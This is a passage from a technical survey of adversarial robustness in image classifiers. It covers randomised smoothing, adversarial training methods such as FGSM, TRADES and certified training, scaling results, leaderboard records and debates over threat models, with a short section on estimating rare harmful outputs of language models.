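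### Randomised smoothing

Random sampling can support a guarantee about every perturbation if the classifier averages over random noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. The guarantee applies to g, not to f.

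Suppose that f returns class A for noisy versions of x with probability p, and that an adversary moves x by δ. The noisy inputs are then centered on x + δ instead of x. If δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that any classifier must return A with similar probability on both.

To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues consider all base classifiers that return A with probability p around x, and look for the f that returns A least often around x + δ. This f should return A at points that are much more likely under the old cloud than under the new one, because samples land there much less often after the cloud moves. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

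Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For p to be the probability of A around x, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The adversary moves the cloud towards it by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖. So for any f,

probability of A around x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is greater than 1/2, which makes A the most likely class, whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

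R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that in the two-class case, no larger radius can be guaranteed if only p is known about f. For a linear f, smoothing changes no answers and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random samples produce a certified radius that is too large. If the bound on p is correct, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including any chosen by an adversary.

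The number of samples limits the radius. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if f returns A everywhere. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The base classifier also has to recognise images through heavy noise. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of 97, about 200 times the certified radius of 0.5 in the first row of the table. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images for this reason, but the accuracy of g on unchanged images still falls as σ rises. These are their results for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the best σ for each radius:

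| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The certified figures come from 500 test images, so they have standard errors of one to two percentage points. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%.

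Smoothing was the only method at the time that gave guarantees for ImageNet networks, because it makes no assumptions about f. It only requires counting f's predictions on noisy copies of the input, whereas a deterministic verifier must analyze each unit in the network.

### Why the maximum norm is harder

The ℓ2 certificates give only weak guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm. If each of d coordinates changes by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For the first row of the table, this is 0.0013, or about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

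At the usual ε of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image needs a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which is achievable. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

Other kinds of noise do not remove this obstacle. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that if a noise distribution gives an ℓ∞ guarantee for every base classifier, the typical noise in 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to ε√d. They conclude that the noise eventually obscures the image. For noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that the normal distribution has essentially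 the best possible dependence on d.

The conclusion about images drowned in noise depends on where the extra dimensions come from. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise. If each side has k times as many pixels, averaging blocks of k × k pixels cuts the noise by a factor of k, and √d grows by the same factor. Enlarging a picture therefore need not shrink the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify. Both impossibility results also concern guarantees that do not depend on the details of the base classifier, so a method that uses more information about a particular network might do better.

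A recent method reports much higher certified accuracy, though in the ℓ1 norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear near the input, works out how the noise spreads through this linear version, and approximates the resulting class probabilities with a standard distribution. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with the best earlier method it lists, both using uniform noise:

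| ℓ1 radius | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 85.0% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% | 82.7% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% | 81.0% |

The new figures barely fall as the radius grows sixfold, which is a reason for caution. A linear version of a network is an approximation, and the noise can move inputs well outside the region where the approximation is accurate. The results are certificates only if the calculation also bounds this error. Otherwise, Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER applies to them too.

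### Correctness on most perturbations

One can also aim to limit the share of perturbations that cause errors, rather than use a sampled share to estimate the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, as a balance between average-case and worst-case performance. This method replaces the highest loss in the perturbation set with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the set. Under the 0-1 loss, an input counts as an error only if the classifier fails on more than a share ρ of its perturbations. Setting ρ to 0 gives the adversarial risk, except that failures with zero probability do not count.

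The requirement is much easier to check. If 688 random perturbations produce no failure, the share of failures is below 1% with 99.9% confidence, whatever the dimension. The requirement is also much easier to meet. In the example of a linear classifier with 100 equal weights, an input needs a margin of more than 10 to withstand every perturbation, but only about 2.3 to withstand 99% of the random ones.

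The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy can also disappear. In the Tsipras model with 10,000 weak features, a classifier that averages those features has 99.87% accuracy, but an adversary who shifts every feature by 0.06 cuts this to 0.13%. If each feature instead moves by +0.06 or −0.06 at random, the average typically moves by only 0.0006. With ρ = 1%, the classifier has a probabilistic robust accuracy of about 99.8%.

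Such a measure suits disturbances that nobody chose, like sensor noise, provided that the random perturbations resemble the real ones. Webb and colleagues make a similar case for their failure probability, arguing that a self-driving car's network will almost certainly have some failures, so the manufacturer needs to know how likely they are.

An adversary, however, looks for the failures that the tolerance ρ ignores. In the Tsipras example, finding them requires knowing only the sign of each weight, and the classifier's accuracy is 99.8% under random perturbations but 0.13% under adversarial ones. Lowering ρ from 1% to one in a billion would not close this gap, because the adversary's perturbations are far rarer than that. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a reasonable target when perturbations arise by chance, but a high score is not evidence of low adversarial risk.

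### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Rare failures also matter without an adversary if a system handles enough inputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion per query will probably not appear in any test, but a language model that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about once a day.

If a model produces a particular output with probability far below 1/n, a random sample of n inputs will almost always contain no input that produces it, so the sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their benchmark uses transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs are sequences of independently drawn tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rare event is the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.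 To obtain reference values, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight input distributions.

They proposed two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. The second splits each of the model's activation vectors (the internal numbers from which it computes its output) into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. It assumes that the two parts are independent, so n real vectors can be turned into n² artificial ones.

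*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a version of multilevel splitting that also works on activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and moves through that distribution towards the target token. The paper compared the methods on 256 tokens with reference probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The method that recombines activations overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

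None of the methods is precise. The spread of their errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of about 4 to more than 1,000. The reference values are also uncertain for the smallest probabilities, since a probability of 10^−9 corresponds to only about four of the 2^32 inputs.

The choice of tail has a large effect. When Parulekar and Liu replaced the heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one, the loss in their tuning runs typically rose about fivefold. They traced some severe underestimates to a fitted tail that did not match the real activations. They also warn that the sampler may reach activations that no text produces, and that their estimates are not certificates. They have not tested the method on models of modern size.

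Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the much larger number a model will receive in use. For each test query, they estimate the probability, over repeated answers, that the model produces a given harmful output. They then use the highest probabilities to forecast, among other things, the probability for the worst query in a larger set and the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They assume that the upper tail follows the Gumbel form from extreme value theory.

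The forecast can depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose that, on some scale, one test query in 100 scores above 1 and one in 1,000 scores above 2. If the tail falls exponentially, one query in a million scores above 5. If it falls like a normal distribution matched to the same two observations, about one in 27 million does. Both tails fit the test data, but the forecasts differ by a factor of 27.

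Jones and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their experiments. A log-normal fit moderately underestimated the extreme probabilities, so its forecasts of the share of queries above the threshold were far too low. They report that their Gumbel method predicted these shares well, even for outputs that had not appeared in the test set. This is evidence that the assumed tail suited the queries and models they tested, but queries from a different source may have a different tail.

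These methods estimate the probability of a rare event, not a supremum. The forecast for the worst query covers only the worst of a given number of random queries, so it rises with that number and is not an upper bound for deliberately written queries. If one query in 10^50 always triggers a harmful output, it is correct to forecast that a billion random queries will almost certainly not produce that output, but someone who searches for the query may still find it.

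## Training experiments with the adversarial objective

Attacks, verifiers and random samples all describe a network whose training is over. Adversarial training runs the attack earlier, while the parameters are still changing, so that the network learns from the inputs that currently fool it. The objective is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(m_θ(x′), y),

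where θ stands for the network's parameters and, for each training pair (x, y), the maximum runs over all x′ in the perturbation set of x. Marro and Lombardi's Σ2P-completeness result suggests that no efficient method solves such problems exactly. In practice, an attack stands in for the maximum and gradient descent for the minimum.

### One step of adversarial training

A typical step works as follows:

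1. Draw a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image with the network's current parameters, for example with ten steps of PGD.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Move the parameters a small distance against this gradient.

The next step needs a new attack, because the worst points move when the parameters change.

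For a linear classifier, the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss, so we can compute a training step by hand. Suppose both weights are 1, the input is (0.5, 0.04) with label +1, and ε is 0.1. The worst change lowers the two coordinates to 0.4 and −0.06. Under the logistic loss, each weight changes in proportion to its input coordinate. With a learning rate of 1, ordinary training raises the weights by 0.184 and 0.015. Adversarial training raises the first by 0.166 but lowers the second by 0.025, because the sign of the attacked second coordinate now matches the wrong label. Over many inputs, this drives a feature's weight towards zero if the feature agrees with the label by less than about ε. Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern in their handwritten-digit classifiers.

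### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Step 3 holds the attacked images fixed, although the worst points depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss after the change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, that g and its gradient in θ are continuous, and that a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

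∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

At the old parameters, no other change to the input gives a higher loss than δ*. After a tiny change in the parameters, searching for a new worst point can therefore add only a negligible amount to the loss, so the gradient at δ* is the gradient of the maximum. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves a version of this for losses that are strongly concave in the input, meaning they curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

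If several changes tie for the maximum, a step against the gradient at one of them can increase the maximum. Let g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂ with δ between −1 and 1, so that its maximum over δ is φ = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ₂ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 times the gradient against it lowers θ₁ by 0.1 and moves θ₂ to −0.2, which raises φ by 0.3. The theorem still gives the slope of φ in any direction, as the largest slope of g in that direction over all maximisers.

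An approximate maximiser can cause the same problem even without a tie. Suppose the perturbation set contains two candidate points with losses 1 + θ and 0.99 − θ. At θ = 0, an attack that finds the second point produces an update that raises θ. If θ rises to 0.1, the loss at that point falls to 0.89, but the true maximum rises from 1 to 1.1. A training step can therefore increase the worst-case loss even when the attack comes within 1% of the maximum. ReLU networks also violate the continuity condition wherever a unit switches on or off.

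Training against a fixed attack minimises only the surrogate adversarial risk. Gradient descent can lower this risk by making the network more robust or by making the attack miss more of the adversarial examples that exist.

### Training against a single step

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that the gradient gives. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested whether such a weak attack is enough for training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and evaluated them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

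| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

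The two networks with 0.00% had learned to resist only the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. It sets in partway through training. When they stopped the run in the first row early, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since the two collapsed networks have two of the three highest clean accuracies in the table.

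The size of the training perturbations suggests an explanation. A step of 8/255 from the original image puts every pixel at its limit, except pixels that are already near black or white. A step of 16/255 from any starting point does the same after projection. With either step, the network trains only on corners of the perturbation set, and it can classify those correctly while failing on images halfway to them. A step of 8/255 from a random start leaves some pixels short of the limit. If the start is uniform and does not affect the signs of the gradient, the perturbation has about 82% of the maximum Euclidean length, or about 89% with a step of 10/255.

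*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of the random start to this shortening, because FGSM treats the loss as linear and this approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. It also tests another explanation, that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Training with a less varied form of ten-step PGD gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%, against 50.48% for the standard form, so variety was not essential.

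A random start only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. It fails sooner at larger ε. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) reports a collapse in the ninth pass at 16/255. Around that time, more and more of the single-step examples fail to fool the network they were made for. Lin prevented the collapse by penalising such examples, which supports the view that a failing inner search is part of the cause and not just a symptom.

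Training on a few batches from a stronger attack can also restore a collapsed network. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run without random starts that switched briefly to PGD whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several remedies that change the single-step training itself, including GradAlign, which keeps the gradients at clean and attacked images similar, and N-FGSM, which uses larger perturbations and omits the projection. All of these remedies depend on checking the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

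### TRADES

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains on the two parts of their decomposition separately. Let p(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. The loss for one image is

cross-entropy at x + β × max D(p(x), p(x′)),

where the maximum runs over the perturbation set. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two lists are equal and grows as they move apart. The first term stands in for the expected risk and the second for the boundary term, and β sets the balance between them.

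A training step first computes p(x) on the clean image. PGD then searches for the x′ whose probabilities differ most from p(x), without using the label. The search has to start slightly away from x because the divergence is at its minimum at x, where its gradient is zero. The update then lowers the sum of the cross-entropy on the clean image and β times the divergence. If there are two classes and the attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the clean cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the total is 1.24, most of it from the divergence. Mądry and colleagues' objective would use only the cross-entropy at x′, which is 0.51.

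Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with both methods. At ε = 8/255, TRADES gave a clean accuracy of 79.67% and a robust accuracy of 47.62% under AutoAttack. Training on the PGD examples alone gave 82.92% and 46.74%. TRADES was therefore 0.9 points higher in robust accuracy but 3.3 points lower in clean accuracy.

TRADES can also produce masked gradients, even though it uses a multi-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that in some runs accuracy was much higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Most of the difference came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as a warning sign of masked gradients.

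The problem appeared in only some runs with identical settings, and its frequency depended on β, the batch size and the learning rate. The result of a sound evaluation of one TRADES network therefore may not hold for another trained with the same recipe. Talluri lists adding Gaussian noise to the training images as a proposed remedy.

### Robust overfitting

Even when the training attack works, a network can become robust on its training images but not on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. The error under attack kept falling on the training images. On the test images it fell until soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose for the rest of training. In ordinary training, the test error of such networks usually keeps falling or levels off.

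Robust overfitting differs from the single-step collapse, in which stronger attacks fool the network even on its training images. A robustly overfitted network resists strong attacks on its training images but is vulnerable on new ones. Lin argues that both phenomena, and ordinary overfitting, involve networks memorising particular training patterns.

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains from nearly all previously published improvements to adversarial training. Some of those improvements may therefore have worked mainly by delaying overfitting. Early stopping has since become routine. Wang and colleagues, for example, report the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD. If researchers use the test images to choose that version, the reported accuracy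 will be slightly too high.

More data also helps. Schmidt and colleagues' theory predicts that low adversarial risk can require many more examples than low expected risk, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 may be too few. The most robust networks are now trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

### A penalty that makes the inner problem easy

Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed limit on the perturbation with a price. For each input x, their loss is

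φ_γ(x) = max over x′ of [ ℓ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ],

where ℓ(x′) is the loss at x′ with the label of x and γ is the price per unit of squared Euclidean distance. The adversary may go anywhere but has to pay for the distance.

A large enough penalty coefficient γ makes the maximisation easy. Suppose the loss is smooth and its second derivative is at most L in every direction. The penalty contributes −2γ, so the second derivative of the whole expression is at most L − 2γ. If 2γ is greater than L, this is negative, so the expression is strictly concave and gradient ascent reaches its maximum quickly. The maximum occurs at only one point, so Danskin's theorem applies without ties.

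Solving the maximization approximately does limited harm here. If L = 3 and γ = 2, any point whose value is within 0.005 of the maximum lies within 0.1 of the maximizer. The training gradient is then also close to the correct one, provided that it changes smoothly with the input. Sinha and colleagues prove that such errors add a fixed amount to the final inaccuracy and do not accumulate over the training steps.

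The same loss gives a guarantee. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss at any x′ is at most φ_γ(x) + γ‖x′ − x‖². If an adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, averaging gives

adversarial risk ≤ average of φ_γ(x) + γε².

If the maximisation is exact, this bound holds for the test images without further assumptions. Extending it to the whole data distribution requires an allowance for sampling error, and Sinha and colleagues concede that theirs may be too large for security-critical use.

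The experiments used MNIST, with smooth units in place of ReLUs and 15 steps of gradient ascent per image. All the networks compared had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. The network trained with the adversarial objective matched or outperformed networks trained with FGSM or PGD under PGD attacks with small budgets, but did worse under large budgets. The expression being maximized was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the argument for an exact maximum did not cover the other 2%. The paper describes its concavity check, which computes second derivatives for each image, as approximate.

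The guarantee becomes weak at the perturbation sizes used for photographs. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of about 3.0. With γ = 1, the term γε² alone is therefore about 3.0, which is more than the cross-entropy of random guessing among ten classes (about 2.3).

### Training on an upper bound

Certified training uses a verifier instead of an attack. For each training image, it computes an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy from the verifier's interval or linear bounds, then changes the parameters to lower that upper bound. The bounds are computed with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so backpropagation works through them as it does through the network.

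The objective in this case is the adversarial risk plus the slack in the bounds, and training can lower it by reducing either. For example, a network that computes c × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) for x between −1 and 1, where c is positive, has a highest output of c, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2c. Any c below 1.5 would keep the output below 1.5, but training has to push c below 0.75 for interval arithmetic to prove it, which halves the range the network could have had.

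The loss of accuracy is large in practice. The CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 verification competition, trained to be easy to verify, had a clean accuracy of about 57% and a certified accuracy of about 35% at ε = 8/255. Wang and colleagues' networks, trained on PGD examples, had clean accuracies of 83% to 87% and accuracies of 47% to 51% under AutoAttack at the same ε. The AutoAttack figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, but Wong and colleagues observed in 2020 that certified guarantees lag behind the robustness that adversarial training seems to achieve.

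### How robustness grows with scale

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much adversarial training could improve with more computation. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of their image generators and varied in quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. All 238 training runs used TRADES with β = 5 and ten PGD steps, and each run used almost every synthetic image only once.

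They fitted the results with formulas of the type

loss = A/N^p + B/D^q + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, while E is a floor that neither can lower. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the images. One fit predicted the losses on images from two generators that had played no part in fitting it.

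With good synthetic data, the best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the data set at nearly the same rate. For a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times as large and the data set should have about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record network was too large for the computation used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation.

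The largest run used 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million synthetic images and the original training set. The resulting network had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy.

The fitted curves flatten out at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. An extrapolation this large depends heavily on the chosen formula. Two of their formulas give similar minimum losses, 0.48 and 0.52, but both are based on the same type of network and the same training method,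 so the 90% ceiling is a forecast for that combination rather than a limit on all classifiers.

### Whether people reach the same ceiling

One explanation for the floor comes from the earlier labelling test on the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the three human labellers would have averaged 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, and GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%. The human average is very close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that part of the remaining error comes from attacks that change what the picture shows.

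The close match is weaker support than it looks. An average of 90.46% means the labellers got about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images right. They also labelled the unattacked versions, and the reported fall of 25% implies they got about 85% of those right if the fall is relative, or about 89% if it is in percentage points. So about a third of their errors would have occurred without any attack, because the pictures are tiny and hard to read.

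The attack also targeted the network, not the labellers. An attack aimed at human vision might fool people more often, and an attack on another network would produce different images. The human average therefore doesn't measure people's adversarial accuracy, and its agreement with the curve may be partly luck. The test does support the narrower conclusion that, at ε = 8/255, scoring 100% on this benchmark would require answers that most people would call wrong.

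### Records since 2024

The record has risen only slightly since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Amini and colleagues produced it in 2024 with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of a finished robust network. They applied it to the 73.71% network and raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points.

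Part of this gain could be an artefact, because suppressing small variations can also suppress the gradients that an attack needs. AutoAttack cannot rule this out, because that would require an attack designed for MeanSparse.

According to Bunzel, the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress over the longer run is clear, since Mądry and colleagues' own network is only 44.04% accurate under AutoAttack. But the leaderboard shows no improvement in the two years before July 2026. It covers only submitted networks, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

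### The price in clean accuracy and computation

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, which hides what robustness costs on unchanged images. Bunzel compared each network on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. One reference was the best ordinary network published up to the same year, and another was an ordinary network of the same architecture where a published figure existed. The gaps are averages in percentage points of clean accuracy, and the robust accuracies are results under AutoAttack:

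| Images and limit | Gap to best ordinary network of the year | Gap to same architecture | Most robust network: clean accuracy | Most robust network: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.4 | 14.0 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

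The first gap overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have better architectures and more training data. On ImageNet, the reference for recent years is CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images. The second gap is a fairer comparison but covers fewer networks, only 41 of the 98 in the first row and 10 of the 38 in the third. Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and software collections instead of retraining the networks under common conditions.

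The averages include many old networks, and newer ones lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, against 99.50% for the best ordinary network. They still misclassify about 6.4% of unchanged images, roughly 13 times the best ordinary network's 0.5%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary network, at 4.27 points.

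It is unclear from these figures whether the gap comes from the data distribution or from the training, but it shrinks with more synthetic data, which suggests that at least part of it is avoidable.

Robust training also takes more computation. A step of ordinary training requires about as much as three forward passes through the network, one forward and the equivalent of two backward. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for a step of TRADES with ten PGD steps:

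- 20 for the attack, which needs one forward pass and a cheaper backward pass per PGD step
- 1 for the clean image's probabilities, which the attack uses as its reference
- 6 for the loss and the parameter update on the clean and attacked images together

Each step therefore takes nine times as much computation, not counting any increase in the size of the network or data set. Single-step training reduces the factor to about two. Wong and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes, with 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and an ImageNet network in 12 hours, with 43% accuracy at 2/255.

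### A better balance in 2026

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by perturbing some training images less. These were images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual ε. Perturbing them less during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. A plausible reason is that the network would have failed on most of these images at the full ε anyway, so forcing it to fit them distorted the decision boundary for little benefit.

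Their method, RAAT, combines this change with a second term in the loss. The term takes attacked versions of two altered copies of an image, blends them, and asks that the network's answer to the blend match the blend of its answers to the two copies. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are averages of three runs:

| Training method | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10: clean | WideResNet-28-10: AutoAttack |
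|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT has the best balance of clean and robust accuracy of the three methods, but the gains are small. Compared with training on PGD examples alone, it raises robust accuracy by 1.2 points on the smaller network and 0.8 on the larger, without lowering clean accuracy. On the larger network, TRADES is slightly more robust than RAAT, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. Results varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

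The measured improvement also depends on the attack used for evaluation. RAAT++, a second version of the method, beats training on PGD examples by 3.1 points on ResNet-18 under ten-step PGD, the kind of attack it trained against, but by only 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

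## Evidence from systems in use

Each robust accuracy in the previous section covers one perturbation set, usually all images within 8/255 of the original. Someone trying to get a scam page past a filter has no reason to stay within that limit. Adversarial risk over a small ball matters in practice only if it helps predict failures under the changes that attackers and accidents produce.

### The dispute over small perturbations

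Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that most research on defences studies a game unrelated to any specific security problem. In this game, the attacker receives a random input from the data distribution and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. The attackers they did find work under other constraints:

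- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will accept cropping or a wide border.
- A spammer or malware author can write the whole input from scratch, as long as it still delivers the advertisement or runs the malicious code.
- A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show the camera anything.

Papers on defences often give the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that only self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs over, so the cars' designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still described it as unclear how the small-perturbation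 model applies to deployed vision systems.

In an even simpler attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 1/e attempts on average if the error rate is e. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's analysis misclassify about 6.4% of unchanged images, so this attack needs about 16 attempts, compared with 200 for the best ordinary network. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees on this point in a separate passage, arguing that attackers also care whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many networks. The single-step gradient attack picks out one point per image, a set with no volume, yet it reliably finds errors in undefended networks.

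Uesato and colleagues had already given a different reason for studying the small ball, which is that anyone seeking a worst-case guarantee must also solve this simpler problem. If an attacker can reach every point in the ball, a network that fails inside it also fails against that attacker. A network with no errors inside the ball may still fail outside it. Some attackers cannot reach every point, so they may be unable to exploit an error inside the ball. Someone who paints a road sign, for example, does not control each pixel that a camera records.

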